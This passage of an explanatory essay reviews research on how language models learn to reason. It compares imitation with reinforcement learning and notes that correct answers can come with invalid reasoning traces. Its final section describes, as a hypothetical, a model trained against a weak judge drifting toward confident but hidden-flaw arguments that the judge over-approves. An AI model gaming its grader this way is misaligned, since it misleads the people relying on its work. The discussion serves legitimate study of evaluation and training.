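In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models trained only by imitation. They used artificial word problems in which software can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one example, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees gets the arithmetic right only because both numbers are 21.

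The researchers trained small models on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, right answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces contained no errors in form or arithmetic, so a person skimming them could easily have missed what was wrong.

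A model trained on traces that belonged to entirely different problems still answered 82% of the problems within the training range correctly, although it never wrote a valid trace. This was mostly because it did well on short problems. On longer ones, it did little better than always guessing zero.

These experiments show that good final answers are weak evidence of a sound method, especially on unfamiliar problems. This matters more for a scientific hypothesis or a legal argument, where people often rely on the reasoning because they can't check the conclusion directly. The experiments don't show what the models computed internally, since a model might reason correctly without writing its reasoning down accurately.

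### Do skills from checkable tasks carry over?

Perhaps a model can learn to reason by training on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then apply the skill elsewhere. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares how well reasoning models retain and extend their abilities after such training. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally improved on other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming, and on tasks that require little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning also helped with some other reasoning tasks but often made models worse at tasks that require little reasoning.

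Reinforcement learning changed the models less than fine-tuning did. It mainly altered the probabilities of a few relevant words, such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning altered those of many words unrelated to the task. Some fine-tuned models also began to write long deliberations in response to simple requests.

A further experiment partly explains the difference. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, a slide deck by the study's co-author Xiang Yue (not the Yue of the Tsinghua experiments), reports that fine-tuning also transferred well when the model trained on its own outputs. Reinforcement learning still did better, because lowering the probability of failed attempts produced longer reasoning and higher scores. Penalizing drift from a reference model had little effect.

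The comparison also depends on when imitation stops. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models throughout fine-tuning on tasks unlike those in the training data. Performance first rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning afterwards mostly restored what the models had lost, and the best performance often came from an earlier point in fine-tuning. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with imitation that went on too long.

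Reinforcement learning also causes some forgetting. Yue reports that after either kind of training, models could get 6.1% to 16% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong, even when their overall score improved.

Researchers can measure whether skills transfer to a task only if they have some way of scoring it. A model that improves at mathematics and science questions may also become better at planning a city's water supply, but its scores on those questions can't establish that. Like mathematics, planning requires careful deduction from facts, but the planner must also judge which facts matter and which sources to trust.

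### When demonstrations may be the better source

Copying good work may be safer than training a model to pass a weak check. Suppose a judge approves 85% of sound legal arguments, but 95% of confident, well-written ones with a hidden flaw. Training on the judge's approval pushes a model towards the flawed arguments, even if it began by writing mostly sound ones. A model that exactly copies lawyers whose arguments are sound 70% of the time would stay at 70%.

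Imitation keeps that advantage only while the demonstrations are better than what training on the judge's rewards would produce. A more reliable judge can help the model outperform its demonstrators, but the model then depends on what the judge can recognise. Using another language model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove the human limit, because language models learn much of what counts as good work from people. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, strong models improved little on their weak supervisors at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, which gives some reason for caution.

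Developers can rely less on the judge by directly checking the parts of a task that can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one experiment in which combining exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. In a legal brief, software can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match. Trial and error could therefore make a model more reliable than any lawyer at citing and quoting cases. To learn which argument to make, the model would still need good examples, a grader's opinion or the eventual ruling. A ruling may take years and shows only what persuaded one court.
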